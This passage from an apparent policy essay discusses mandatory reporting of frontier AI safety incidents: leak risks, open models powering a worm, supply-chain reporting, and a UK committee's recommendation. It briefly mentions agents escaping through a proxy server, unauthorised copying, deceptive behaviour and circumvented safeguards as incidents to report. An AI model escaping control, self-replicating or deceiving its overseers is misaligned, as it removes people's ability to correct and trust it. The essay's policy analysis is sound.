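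The burden a rule places on companies also affects whether it can become law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) notes that some members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but that a bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. He sees an opening for a light law that addresses core concerns. A short reporting duty would fit that description better than compulsory audits before release, although he does not propose one in that article.

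### The objection that reports could leak dangerous detail

A good incident report may explain how an agent got through a barrier that other companies still use. A thief who obtained the agency's files could learn which developers had unfixed weaknesses. Wei and Heim acknowledge that sharing information about security vulnerabilities carries risks, but they say that sharing information about safety hazards is essential to learning.

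An agency can usually warn developers about a failure without revealing the details that would help an attacker. It could say that agents had escaped through a particular type of proxy server, and withhold the exact commands until everyone had installed a fix. The developer's first notice to the agency need not contain those commands either. Investigators could examine them on the developer's premises, which would leave less in the government's files for a thief to steal.

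Some information will be too sensitive to share even then, such as workable instructions for a biological weapon that a model has produced. The agency would have to keep the instructions secret and tell other developers only which safeguard had failed. Those developers would still learn more than if the company had told nobody.

Companies and officials can use secrecy to hide embarrassing failures. A law could require the agency to publish a summary of each serious incident once the danger had passed, and to explain any delay.

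### Open models and smaller developers

Even a perfect reporting rule for frontier developers would miss many AI failures. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread between devices. The models' developers could neither see nor report such an attack.

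Matias and Zhang also object to thresholds based on computing power, because these cannot account for what a model does once someone turns it into an agent. They would instead consider how independently the system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and about half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments. A modest model with access to a hospital's records may need closer attention than a far more powerful one that only answers trivia questions.

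The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that if lawmakers define the frontier too broadly, relatively harmless models will face unnecessary regulation. A reporting rule that applied to every maker of an agent tool would carry this risk, since many of them are individuals or tiny firms without a lawyer.

Matias and Zhang propose spreading reporting across the supply chain, so that companies that deploy AI report failures as well as those that train it. Congress could scale the requirements to size and risk. A bank or hospital that gave agents control of important systems might have to report serious incidents, while a hobbyist could use a voluntary form. Frontier developers run the most capable models before anyone else has them, so the case for requiring them to report still holds. But a federal agency should not treat their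 reports as representative of AI failures in general.

### The British committee's recommendation

Britain has no law specifically on frontier AI safety and relies on companies to cooperate. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November 2026 that this was not enough. It named the absence of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten critical gaps and made recommendations to address each of them. Its main argument is that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. The committee acknowledges that the AI Security Institute has done valuable work through such cooperation, but points out that the institute is not a regulator.

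The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had already indicated what such a duty might cover. Its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions that MPs might put to the four companies in October. One is whether they accept mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents, including deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and evidence that human control might be failing.

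None of those four examples requires anyone to have been harmed, so the list is broader than SB 53 or the AI Act. It would cover the unauthorised copy in the earlier example, and probably the message board. "Evidence that human control may be failing" would still need a definition, or companies would disagree about what it means, as they do about loss of control.

The committee does not present reporting as sufficient, and says that no single approach can address the risks. The other gaps it identifies include weak controls on internal testing and the lack of a power to halt deployment. Britain also has more difficulty than Congress would, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. The committee is now taking evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency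 in 2027.
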